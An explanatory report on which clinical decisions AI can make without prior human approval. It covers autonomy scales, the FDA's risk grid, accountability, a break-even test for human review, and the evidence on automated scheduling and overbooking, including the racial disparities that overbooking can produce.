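# AI-initiated decisions in health care: which ones AI can take, and who answers for them

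## What changes when AI starts a decision instead of advising on one?

Health systems have used software to advise staff for decades. This software, called clinical decision support, flags drug interactions, scores a patient's risk of getting worse and marks suspicious areas on scans, and a doctor or nurse then decides what to do. Some hospitals, clinics and companies now let software act first. It books the visit, sets the urgency, calls the response team or renews the prescription, and a person checks later or not at all. This raises the questions of which decisions software can safely make and who answers for its mistakes.

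An overdue blood test shows the difference between advising on a decision and starting one. Suppose a patient with diabetes should have a twice-yearly HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over roughly three months, but last had one nine months ago. The clinic's software can display the date of the last test in red when the doctor opens the record, or recommend a new test. It can also prepare the order and place it once the doctor clicks, or place the order overnight and notify the doctor in the morning.

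The display, the recommendation and the one-click order are AI-assisted decisions, since nothing reaches the laboratory until a clinician approves it. The overnight order is an AI-initiated decision because it takes effect without a staff member's prior approval, though someone may be able to stop or reverse it. If the clinic also drops the morning notice, no clinician supervises individual orders, and the ordering is fully autonomous.

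### The stages of a decision

Automation researchers have long split decisions into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four jobs a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A designer can automate each job to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, uses a similar split. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives the report's stages as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option.

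Neither list treats permission as a separate stage. Health care needs that stage because a medical student may know which test a patient needs and still have no right to order it. Adding it gives five stages: sensing (the record shows that an HbA1c test is overdue), recommending (a new test is the right response), authorising (someone permits the order), executing (the order goes to the laboratory) and reviewing (someone checks afterwards whether it was right).

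| | Sensing | Recommending | Authorising | Executing | Reviewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Software | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| Recommendation | Software | Software | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| One-click order | Software | Software | Clinician | Software | Clinician |
| Overnight order | Software | Software | Nobody for this patient; the clinic, in advance, for all such patients | Software | Clinician, from the morning notice |

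The clinic permitted the overnight order when it switched the software on. It decided once, for a whole class of patients, that overdue HbA1c tests could be ordered without asking the doctor. Hospitals do something similar when they issue standing orders, which let a nurse give a vaccine or draw blood without calling a doctor, but the nurse still looks at the patient. With the overnight order, the clinic has replaced prior review, in which a person checks each decision before it takes effect, with retrospective review, in which a person checks all decisions or a sample of them later.

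A doctor can approve an order with one click and almost no review. People tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias), and a doctor with forty drafts to sign may read none of them. The one-click order still counts as AI-assisted, because the software cannot proceed without the doctor.

### Who starts the process, and whose approval it needs

"AI-initiated" can mean that the AI started the process without being asked or that it acted without a human's approval, and either can happen without the other. A program that searches every record at night and leaves draft orders in the doctor's queue starts the process unasked, but the orders don't take effect until the doctor signs them. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical uses of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and write language),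 describes agents like this, which fetch context from the chart, prepare orders, messages and referrals, and then wait for a human to sign off. If a doctor instead types "sort out the overdue tests on my list" and an agent places thirty orders without showing them to the doctor, the doctor started the process but didn't approve any of the orders.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate who starts a task from how autonomous the agent is. They define the user as the human or AI that makes the initial request, and autonomy as how far the designer meant the agent to operate without the user's involvement. Everyday usage is looser. Doctors and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* described a possible shift towards delegating parts of a workflow to systems that could initiate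 and coordinate several activities in a row. That description covers both the nightly drafts and the thirty orders.

This report classifies decisions by approval, because that is the last point at which a person had to agree before something happened to the patient. The thirty orders are therefore AI-initiated and the nightly drafts are AI-assisted, though these labels sound odd in ordinary English.

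### Machines that already act

Some medical devices already act on patients without anyone approving each action. An implantable defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose through the day and night. Nobody could approve each shock in time, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave both kinds of device as examples of autonomous devices. Agler defined these as devices that perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. The examples also include imaging software that helps to identify abnormalities, which would usually be AI-assisted in the sense above, so Agler's term "autonomous"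 is broader than "AI-initiated".

These devices are easier to trust because they can do so little. A pump takes in glucose readings and some settings, and it delivers insulin within limits. It cannot misread a cardiologist's letter or order an X-ray. Even so, any device that acts may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, a risk that Agler lists. How serious that risk is depends on the override window, the time after an AI action during which someone can still prevent its harm. The window is practically nil for a shock, but for the overnight blood test it lasts until the needle goes in.

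### What learned models and agents add

A language-model agent can affect a patient in many more ways than a pump can. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and sets no policy. Generative AI means models that produce new text, images or other content. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the agency sees four differences from older software: these devices can accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs, perform multiple subtasks, and change over time as someone alters the model, its prompts or its guardrails.

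Each of these affects the HbA1c order. A simple rule compares two dates, but an agent can also read a note that says "bloods done at the hospital last week" and rightly skip the order, or misread the note and skip an order the patient needed. It may also act differently on the same record from one day to the next. If the supplier updates the underlying model, the agent's behaviour can change even though the clinic has changed nothing.

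Researchers have started to test for this variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran agents five times on the same cases from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 clinically derived tasks. Some of these tasks resemble the HbA1c case in that the right answer depends on a laboratory value or how old that value is, and sometimes the right answer is to order nothing. MedAgentBench never carries out an order; it checks the format and reports success to the agent. Across 1,000 runs the agents issued 189 requests for services, and none of them were in the record system afterwards. The test therefore measures what an agent tries to order, but not what follows in a clinic, where someone has to draw the blood and read the result.

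Vendors apply the word "agent" to almost anything. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) contrasts agents with older clinical software. A predictive model gives an estimate at one point in time, rule-based decision support responds when preset thresholds are crossed, and a chatbot writes fluently but has no lasting goal and no authority to act. An agent keeps track of the patient over time and breaks a clinical goal into tasks. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 223 studies, used a broader definition, counting any system that worked in loops, called outside tools or databases, kept a memory across steps or coordinated several roles. It found that most of the research was still confined to benchmarks and controlled settings.

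A sequence of actions is harder to supervise than a single output. A static model produces a result for someone to review. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes agents as starting sequences of actions that can run for hours or days, and changing their behaviour based on intermediate results. By the time a reviewer sees the end of such a sequence, the agent may have based several actions on one early mistake.

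To start a decision, AI also needs access to the record system. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for agents, the software can read laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes. It can also create medication orders, test orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients, all through FHIR, the standard that record systems use to exchange health information. An agent with these permissions can order an HbA1c, but it can also order drugs and refer patients. In October 2025 *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* reported that many agent actions failed because the requests were invalid or did not conform to FHIR. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. If someone notices that no order went out, a malformed request is less worrying than a well-formed order for the wrong patient, which the system would accept.

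MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that some agentic systems may fall outside device regulation, so people may still be using such software on patients.

### Scales of autonomy

The FDA's paper grades software by how independently it acts and by the severity of harm. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of independence from software that produces a health risk score to software that prescribes medication or initiates a set of clinical orders. Others have divided this range into levels, but at different points.

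The scale with money attached is the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the American Medical Association's coding panel revised in May 2026. It guides the wording of CPT codes, and US insurers, public and private, rely on those codes to track and pay for medical services, as Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. Software is "assistive" if it supplies data for a physician to interpret, "augmentative" if it derives a new measure such as a risk score, and "autonomous" if it generates clinically meaningful interpretations by itself. The autonomous category then has three levels:

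- Level I software recommends, and a physician implements or rejects the recommendation.
- Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action, for example through an alert.
- Level III software initiates the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

The AMA's "autonomous" category therefore includes both AI-assisted and AI-initiated decisions. A Level I recommendation takes effect only after a physician acts on it, while a Level II action goes ahead if the physician misses the alert.

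Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The one-click order belongs at the bottom of this scale, with the operator, because the agent executes nothing until the user agrees. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a consequential action, and an observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The overnight order fits neither of these two roles exactly, because the doctor is not asked beforehand but can cancel a single order afterwards. A scale of this kind is incomplete for medicine because it measures the user's control, and the patient is often not the user.

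*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) puts the important break at Level 3, where software first acts on the clinical environment instead of informing someone about it. A clinician still starts the task at Level 3, while Level 4 software starts multi-step work by itself. The scale therefore combines the question of who starts a task with the question of who approves it. Shujaat presents the framework as a concept that nobody has yet validated empirically.

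A product usually has no single level of autonomy, because the level depends on the task and on how the product is set up. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* that no current system fully achieves their top level, full autonomy, yet defibrillators deliver shocks without approval. Both statements are true because Zhu and colleagues are considering a whole workflow, from image quality checks to follow-up scheduling, while a defibrillator does one task. In the car industry, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ties the level to the feature in use at the time, so one car can drive at several levels. Shujaat likewise classifies functional tasks rather than devices. A clinic might let an agent order repeat blood tests without asking, have it draft replies to patients for approval,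 and bar it from prescriptions. Another clinic might buy the same agent and require approval for every action. As Feng and colleagues argue, autonomy is a design decision separate from what the agent is capable of.

### Who answers for the order

Suppose the overnight HbA1c comes back dangerously high. The result goes to the inbox of a doctor who did not order it, among forty other notices. Nobody calls the patient, who ends up in hospital. Agler lists the underlying hazard as loss of situational awareness, meaning that people who interact less with a device may know less about the patient's state.

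An AI-initiated decision involves six parties. The patient bears any harm. The clinician is in charge of the patient's care. The deployer, here the clinic, put the system into use and chose what it may do without being asked. The developer built the system, often on another company's language model. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must still evaluate the finished device. The insurer pays for the test, and is also a deployer if it runs such a system on its own members. The regulator sets the conditions under which companies may sell the system or clinics may use it.

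Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. The clinic owes it to the patient to explain why the software ordered the test and where the result went, and to fix the process, even if the patient was not harmed. Professional responsibility is narrower and covers what a licensed clinician personally owes under the standards of the profession. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who ignores a result, but it has no comparable power over software. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and is one form of accountability. A hospital's insurer may pay the whole claim while the doctor alone faces the board, or a court may find that nobody owes money even though the clinic still owes the patient an explanation.

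*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that a clinician who reviews and endorses each output remains accountable, but that without such review accountability becomes structurally unclear and the patient has no recourse. The paper draws on published accounts of deployments in sub-Saharan Africa. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, for example, software may classify a chest X-ray with no trained reader on site, and the paper reports that nobody tells the patient that an AI system did so. The argument is persuasive about the patient's position, although the paper acknowledges that no systematic study has yet asked patients in the region what they understand. The claim that accountability becomes unclear is harder to accept as a general rule, because identifiable people at the clinic decided to switch on the overnight orders. But there is no agreed rule for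 dividing the consequences. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define who should be accountable when AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm.

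## How can one tell whether a decision is safe to hand over?

Before handing over a decision, a clinic needs to know how much harm a mistake could do, as well as how accurate the software is. The same software might be equally accurate at ordering an HbA1c test overnight and at starting insulin, but a mistaken test order means an unnecessary blood test, while wrongly starting insulin could leave the patient unconscious by morning.

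### What to look for in a decision

Severity is the harm a wrong action would do if nobody caught it. It helps to rate severity separately from likelihood, because a combined score can be the same for a rare disaster and a common nuisance. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), which grades AI advice to people caring for a patient, rates severity assuming the consequence has occurred. It also separates errors of commission (adding inappropriate care) from errors of omission (leaving out needed care). *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI decisions over the course of a patient's illness, likewise counts a missed time-sensitive action as an error. An agent that misreads a note and skips a needed HbA1c test has therefore made an error.

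A decision is safer to hand over if its errors can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about automating software work, not health care, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". A clinic can cancel a wrongly booked appointment, but no one can reliably undo the effects of a clot-dissolving drug. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone. A patient with a wrongly booked appointment may phone the same day, while a slightly wrong dose of thyroid hormone may cause no symptoms for weeks.

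Waiting for a person can also do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, as it would with a defibrillator, nobody can approve each action, so the machine must either act alone or not be used for the task. Most medical decisions leave enough time for a review, but patients can still run out of tablets while a request waits for one.

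The last two properties are how complete the software's information is and whether a written protocol already governs the task. The software may have access to every entry in a clinic's records, but those records may omit a drug the patient gets elsewhere. A protocol gives reviewers a standard to check the software against. It doesn't make a task safe by itself, since hospitals have detailed protocols for some of their most dangerous treatments.

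| | Renewing a blood pressure tablet | Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of a wrong action | Usually minor, occasionally serious | Can cause fatal bleeding in the brain |
| Reversibility | The patient can stop taking the tablet | Little or none |
| Override window | Hours or days, until the patient takes the tablets | Minutes at most |
| Harm from waiting | Small, unless the patient runs out | Brain tissue dies by the minute |
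| When errors come to light | Days to months later | Often within hours |
| Information | The record usually shows the dose and recent tests, but may lack drugs from other clinics | Only the family may know when the symptoms began |
| Written protocol | Common | Standard, with a strict list of exclusions |

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 reduces risk to a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring list four positions along it:

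- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so software that acts on its own does not necessarily carry the highest risk. In the FDA's example, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that autonomously starts a thrombolytic order set (the orders for giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug). Confirmation matters because a positive test has already supplied the main fact the software needs.

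Software that only informs can still rank high on the second axis. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, gives more of the agency's examples. Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Deciding whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, as does adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that some patients with diabetes inject.

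The FDA is also considering what might change a function's place on the grid. A patient may be less able than a doctor to spot a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. Few users can check a measurement that software has extracted from a raw signal, so the agency may rank such functions higher even though they don't tell anyone what to do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the agency treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. For software that decides whether a patient needs more urgent care, the FDA considers both the delayed treatment caused by sending too few people to hospital and the unnecessary care and anxiety caused by sending too many.

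*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more autonomy means less oversight, so an incorrect output is more likely to harm someone. That holds only to the extent that overseers catch errors. If they approve everything, moving from supervised to autonomous action changes the probability of harm very little.

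Covington points out that the grid leaves open whether a given function is a medical device, how much evidence the FDA would want for each region, and how the regions correspond to the existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The label "supervised" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a doctor who approves each action beforehand or one who watches and can step in, which are very different arrangements for the patient.

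In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of the risk, and it wants clinical urgency and the qualifications of any human reviewer to count. The Chamber represents device makers, who would gain from lighter rules, but its complaint about placement seems right for both new products and copies of existing ones, since two companies could describe the same chatbot differently, one as informing and the other as directing.

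The FDA's paper has no separate axis for reversibility or the harm from waiting, but it touches on both elsewhere. Its proposed tests for agents cover human checkpoints before irreversible actions, according to Innolitics. The law firm WSGR reports that the agency also asks whether to judge some devices against the care patients would otherwise get, which might be delayed specialist review or no intervention. The paper had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

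### A break-even test

A clinic choosing whether to keep prior review has to compare two ways of working, and each does some harm. Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

- e is the share of the AI's actions that are wrong.
- s is the average harm done by an error that takes effect.
- d is the share of errors that a reviewer catches in time.
- w is the average harm a patient suffers from waiting for the review.
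- r is the cost of the review, including the care the reviewer could have given someone else.

The harms and the cost (s, w and r) must be in the same units, for which days of healthy life lost will do. Without prior review, the expected harm per case is e·s. With prior review, the errors that slip past the reviewer still do harm, and every patient bears the wait and the cost of the check, so the total is e·(1 − d)·s + w + r. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting without prior review does less expected harm when

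**e·d·s < w + r**

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the burden of the review. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier analysis of whether people or machines should detect faults in a system, uses the same kind of expected-value reasoning. The calculation requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both the human and the machine, and the harms and benefits of each outcome.

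Suppose software handles 1,000 renewals of a blood pressure drug and gets 1% of them wrong. (All numbers here and below are illustrative.) If patients lose two days of healthy life per error on average, and a reviewer catches half of the ten errors, review saves ten days. But suppose also that 20 patients run out of tablets while they wait for review and lose one day each, and that the doctor could have used the review time to save other patients another five days. Review then loses 25 days to save ten, so the clinic does less harm by letting the software renew first. Prior review would be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 2.5%.

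For the clot-dissolving drug, suppose the software wrongly starts treatment in 2% of cases, each error loses the patient 1,500 days (about four years), and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Review then saves an average of 24 days per patient. If the check takes five minutes and each minute of delay loses the patient two days, waiting loses ten days. Review saves more than the delay loses, and the doctor's time is negligible by comparison, so the hospital should keep the review.

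This second result depends on how quickly the reviewer can respond. At 12 minutes, the two arrangements do equal expected harm. If the hospital has to wake a specialist at home and the check takes 20 minutes, waiting loses 40 days, and letting the software act first does less expected harm, even though the FDA's example puts this task among the riskier ones. The hospital also has options that the formula doesn't compare, such as putting a stroke specialist on a video link or having one follow the case while the patient is still in the scanner.

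American prescribers also distinguish refills from other prescriptions, but far fewer of them would let the software act. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 of them about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. For low-risk refills, 23.5% supported it when the patient was not medically complex and 14% when the patient was. Support was 5% or less for every new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. The respondents came from institutional mailing lists, so they may not be typical. They may expect more errors than the example assumes, or worry about who gets the blame, which the formula leaves out.

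### Where the test can mislead

A trial can miss errors that are rare but severe enough to justify prior review. Suppose the clinic got its figure of two days per error from a trial of 1,000 renewals. Suppose also that once in 10,000 renewals the software renews a drug that the patient's failing kidneys can no longer clear, and the patient loses ten years of healthy life. The trial had about a 90% chance of including no such case. If a reviewer would catch half of these cases, prior review saves about another 180 days per 1,000 renewals, far more than the 25 it loses.

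An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) similarly warned that if AI writes patient histories straight into permanent records, its mistakes would severely affect lives once there were enough records. The remedy is to calculate e·d·s for each type of error and add the results. A clinic can then put a hard stop on the dangerous type, for example by refusing to renew certain drugs without a recent kidney test, and let the software handle the rest. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests asking which errors are disproportionately dangerous before giving a system more autonomy.

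A faulty software update can also repeat one mistake for every patient overnight, whereas a doctor who makes ten mistakes in 1,000 renewals probably makes ten different ones on different days. An average error rate does not distinguish between these patterns.

An AI's error rate can be low overall but too high for some patients. An overall rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for 900 patients and 5.5% for the other 100. The smaller group is above the 2.5% break-even point, so those patients would be better off with prior review. They might be people with several illnesses, or people whose records are spread across clinics. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical coordination, would grant autonomy separately for each combination of task, care pathway and hospital unit. It would also monitor gaps between patient groups and reduce autonomy when they exceed a threshold. However,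 if the patients with the highest error rate also wait longest for a doctor, sending all of them to prior review may not help them.

The test so far assumes that reviewers only stop mistakes, but they can also refuse correct renewals. Let f be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks or changes, and h the harm from each such error. The right side of the test then becomes w + r + (1 − e)·f·h. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one in 100 correct renewals and each refusal causes a day of harm, that adds about ten days of harm per 1,000 renewals, which cancels out the ten days saved.

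The value of d also depends on workload, because a doctor checking 200 renewals will probably catch fewer errors than one checking ten. The worked examples assume values of 50% and 80%, and a later section covers the values researchers have measured.

**An unknown error rate.** A clinic often has no reliable value for e before it starts using the software. According to Innolitics, the FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every scenario it might meet, just as nobody tests a doctor that way. Testing can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If a system makes no errors in n representative cases, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the refill software's error rate is below 2.5% would take about 120 renewals without an error. For the clot-dissolving drug with a five-minute review, the break-even error rate is about 0.8%,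 and showing that the software is below it would take around 360 cases without an error. Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without one. These counts also assume that someone can tell whether each case was right, and that neither the model nor the mix of patients changes afterwards. The FDA's paper proposes tests before release and monitoring afterwards, which a later section on staged autonomy describes.

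Another approach is to estimate the chance of error for each patient. The software would act when that chance is below (w + r)/(d·s) and escalate otherwise. Horvitz worked on a similar problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* with LookOut, a program for managing meetings. Lecture slides by Mutlu summarise Horvitz's analysis as two probability thresholds that separate acting, asking the user and doing nothing.

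A confidence threshold only works if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it rates as 1% likely to be wrong are wrong. An overconfident system would pass the threshold in some of the cases that most needed a reviewer. LaRocco and colleagues argue that language models tend to be overconfident, and that one cannot tell from overall accuracy whether a particular prescription is safe. Most of the prescribers they surveyed would not permit autonomous prescribing without calibrated escalation.

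Low expected harm would not be enough for Brown and Yamoah, who hold that a patient or clinician must always be able to have a human review an AI's output before anyone acts on it, however well the system performs. This requires review only on request, which is less demanding than prior review of every case. The refill clinic could meet the requirement by telling patients that software handles renewals and giving them a way to ask for a doctor instead. With a clot-dissolving drug, the patient may be unable to speak, so a clinician or relative would have to be there to ask for the review.

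## Can AI book appointments and assign beds on its own?

Scheduling meets most of the conditions for handing a decision to AI, because a wrong booking rarely does much harm and staff can usually undo it. Clinics already let software send reminders and offer cancelled slots without staff approving each message, and some let AI telephone agents handle whole calls. The evidence on operating lists, beds and staff rosters is weaker, since much of it compares computed schedules with past ones. The main danger is a delay that nobody notices. Rating how urgently a patient needs to be seen is a separate decision, which the next section covers. Medical device law usually doesn't cover purely administrative software.

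### Reminders and telephone agents

Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, has added automated phone calls to its text reminders. Its software picks out patients at high risk of missing a visit and calls them, and the patient can confirm, cancel or reschedule during the call. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the calls with 59,994 high-risk patients. Among those who got only texts, 11.3% missed their appointment, compared with 9.6% of those who also got a call. Completed appointments rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, with the largest increase among Black patients. Penn then adopted the calls at scale, and the gain lasted through six months and more than 244,000 patients.

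Targeted reminders also reduced no-shows in other trials. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites a review in which phone calls to patients at high predicted risk cut no-shows by a median of 39% across three trials, and targeted texts cut them by 9% in one large trial. But no study has compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone, so the prediction itself may add little.

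Besides reminding patients of appointments, telephone agents can use language models to hold a spoken conversation, and several vendors sell them for booking. Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, describe an agent that answered every call to their own Florida practice from March 2026. The queue of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to under ten. The agent passed suspected emergencies and medication problems to clinical staff, and callers could ask for a person at any time.

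Staff still completed the bookings, however, because the agent had no connection to the record system, so the bookings count as AI-assisted under this report's definitions. Reviewers read 837 of the calls and found that 45% concerned appointments. They projected that a fully connected agent could handle 60–70% of those without staff, but they did not measure this. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, since it reports 400 to 500 calls a day but only about 64 "communication encounters".

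Some deployments are more autonomous, but the evidence for them is weaker. Becker's Hospital Review reports that an agent from the vendor Relatient handles 45% of one organisation's inbound calls by itself. The account reads like a customer story, and the handled calls may include simple requests, such as for directions. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke Health intends to let agents handle cardiology scheduling requests autonomously, and recommends starting with reversible, low-risk tasks. BCG's *Transforming Patient Access Centers with AI* (2026) concludes that no single vendor yet supplies a complete virtual agent. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* similarly found, through interviews, that health systems run most products sold as "agentic" under near-total human oversight.

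Some hospitals see no need for an AI agent. The digital chief of Seattle Children's told Wicklund (*AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?*, 2025) that callers there reach a real person within 70 seconds, for less than the cost of building an AI tool.

Human schedulers make unfair decisions too. In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, women posing as patients phoned practices in Texas cities, and Black and Hispanic callers faced barriers to getting a timely appointment. The paper suggests that automated booking might reduce these barriers for routine visits, provided it doesn't create new ones.

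### Filling cancelled slots

When someone cancels, software can offer the slot to patients with later appointments and move whoever accepts, without staff approval. Patients can judge whether the new time is convenient, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it is medically sensible. The change will seldom do harm, since the new date is earlier.

*Patient-Centric Scheduling With the Implementation of Health Information Technology* examined one such tool, Fast Pass. Patients who accepted an offer of an earlier slot saw a doctor an average of 15 days sooner in primary care and 24 days sooner in specialty care. They missed 2.1% of their appointments, compared with 3.4% for similar appointments without an offer. People who accept an earlier slot may be more motivated to attend, so the tool probably explains only part of that difference.

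Some patients also benefit more than others. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), only patients with access to the online portal could use Fast Pass, and *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* warns that unequal portal access may worsen existing inequalities in access to care. A clinic can reduce this effect by phoning patients who have no portal account, or by offering slots first to those whose doctors want them seen soonest. *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling*, which surveyed 127 US health systems and studied ten closely, found that results depended less on the technology than on how each organisation configured and governed it.

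### How overbooking works

A clinic that books one patient per slot wastes the slot when the patient doesn't show up, so many clinics overbook. The newer method, predictive overbooking, has two steps. First, a model trained on past appointments estimates each patient's chance of attending, using factors such as earlier missed visits, insurance type and how far ahead the patient booked. Second, an optimiser searches for the schedule with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. Somebody has to choose the weights, and if they count a minute of the doctor's time as ten minutes of a patient's, the optimiser will overbook heavily.

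Suppose two patients each attend with probability 0.6, independently of each other. If the clinic books only one of them, the doctor sits idle 40% of the time. If it books both into the same slot:

- Both attend 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one of them waits.
- Exactly one attends 48% of the time.
- Neither attends 16% of the time.

Managers like double-booking because it cuts idle time from 40% to 16%. But the 36% chance that both patients attend understates the problem for a patient who turns up, because the other patient will also be there 60% of the time. If visits last 30 minutes and the order is random, a patient who attends waits nine minutes on average.

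Two patients who each attend 90% of the time would both be present in 81% of cases, so the optimiser double-books patients with low predicted attendance instead. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, give an example with five patients and four half-hour slots. Patient *a* gets the first slot, *d* and *e* share the second, *c* gets the third and *b* the last. If *d* and *e* both come, one of them waits half an hour and so does *c*. Patient *a* never waits, and *b* waits only if *c*, *d* and *e* all come. Patients *c*, *d* and *e*, who have the worst places, also have the lowest predicted attendance.

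*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several simulations in which prediction-based overbooking beat random or uniform rules. The evidence from trials is much weaker. The review that Flagel cites found three studies of overbooking, with very low certainty of any effect.

Poor predictions may be one reason. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested the first version of a model from Epic, a large supplier of record systems, on 92,457 patients in north Texas. More than 142 health care organisations use Epic's model. When a patient who missed a visit was compared with one who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier only 58% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, in which developers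 present their own model for strategic double-booking, reports an equivalent figure of 90% for telehealth visits. A clinic shouldn't assume that a developer's figure will hold for its own patients.

Epic's model also overstated the no-show risk for high-risk patients, and double-booking magnifies that error. If two patients each have a predicted 40% chance of attending, both should come 16% of the time. If the true chance is 60%, both will come 36% of the time, more than twice as often as predicted.

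### Who waits in an overbooked clinic

In the United States, Black patients miss more appointments on average than other patients, partly because more of them have low incomes and trouble with transport or time off work. An optimiser can therefore put Black patients in the worst slots even if it has no data on race. To measure this effect, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, analysed the problem mathematically, then applied scheduling methods to simulated data and to records from a specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show risk. The data set covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report, *Study*. With the standard method, Black patients waited about 30% longer than non-Black patients.

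Samorani and colleagues then tried several remedies. Some changed the predictions and others changed what the optimiser minimises. Shanklin and colleagues report the results:

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: individual predictions, lowest total cost | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| Same predicted attendance for everyone | None | 14% |
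| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

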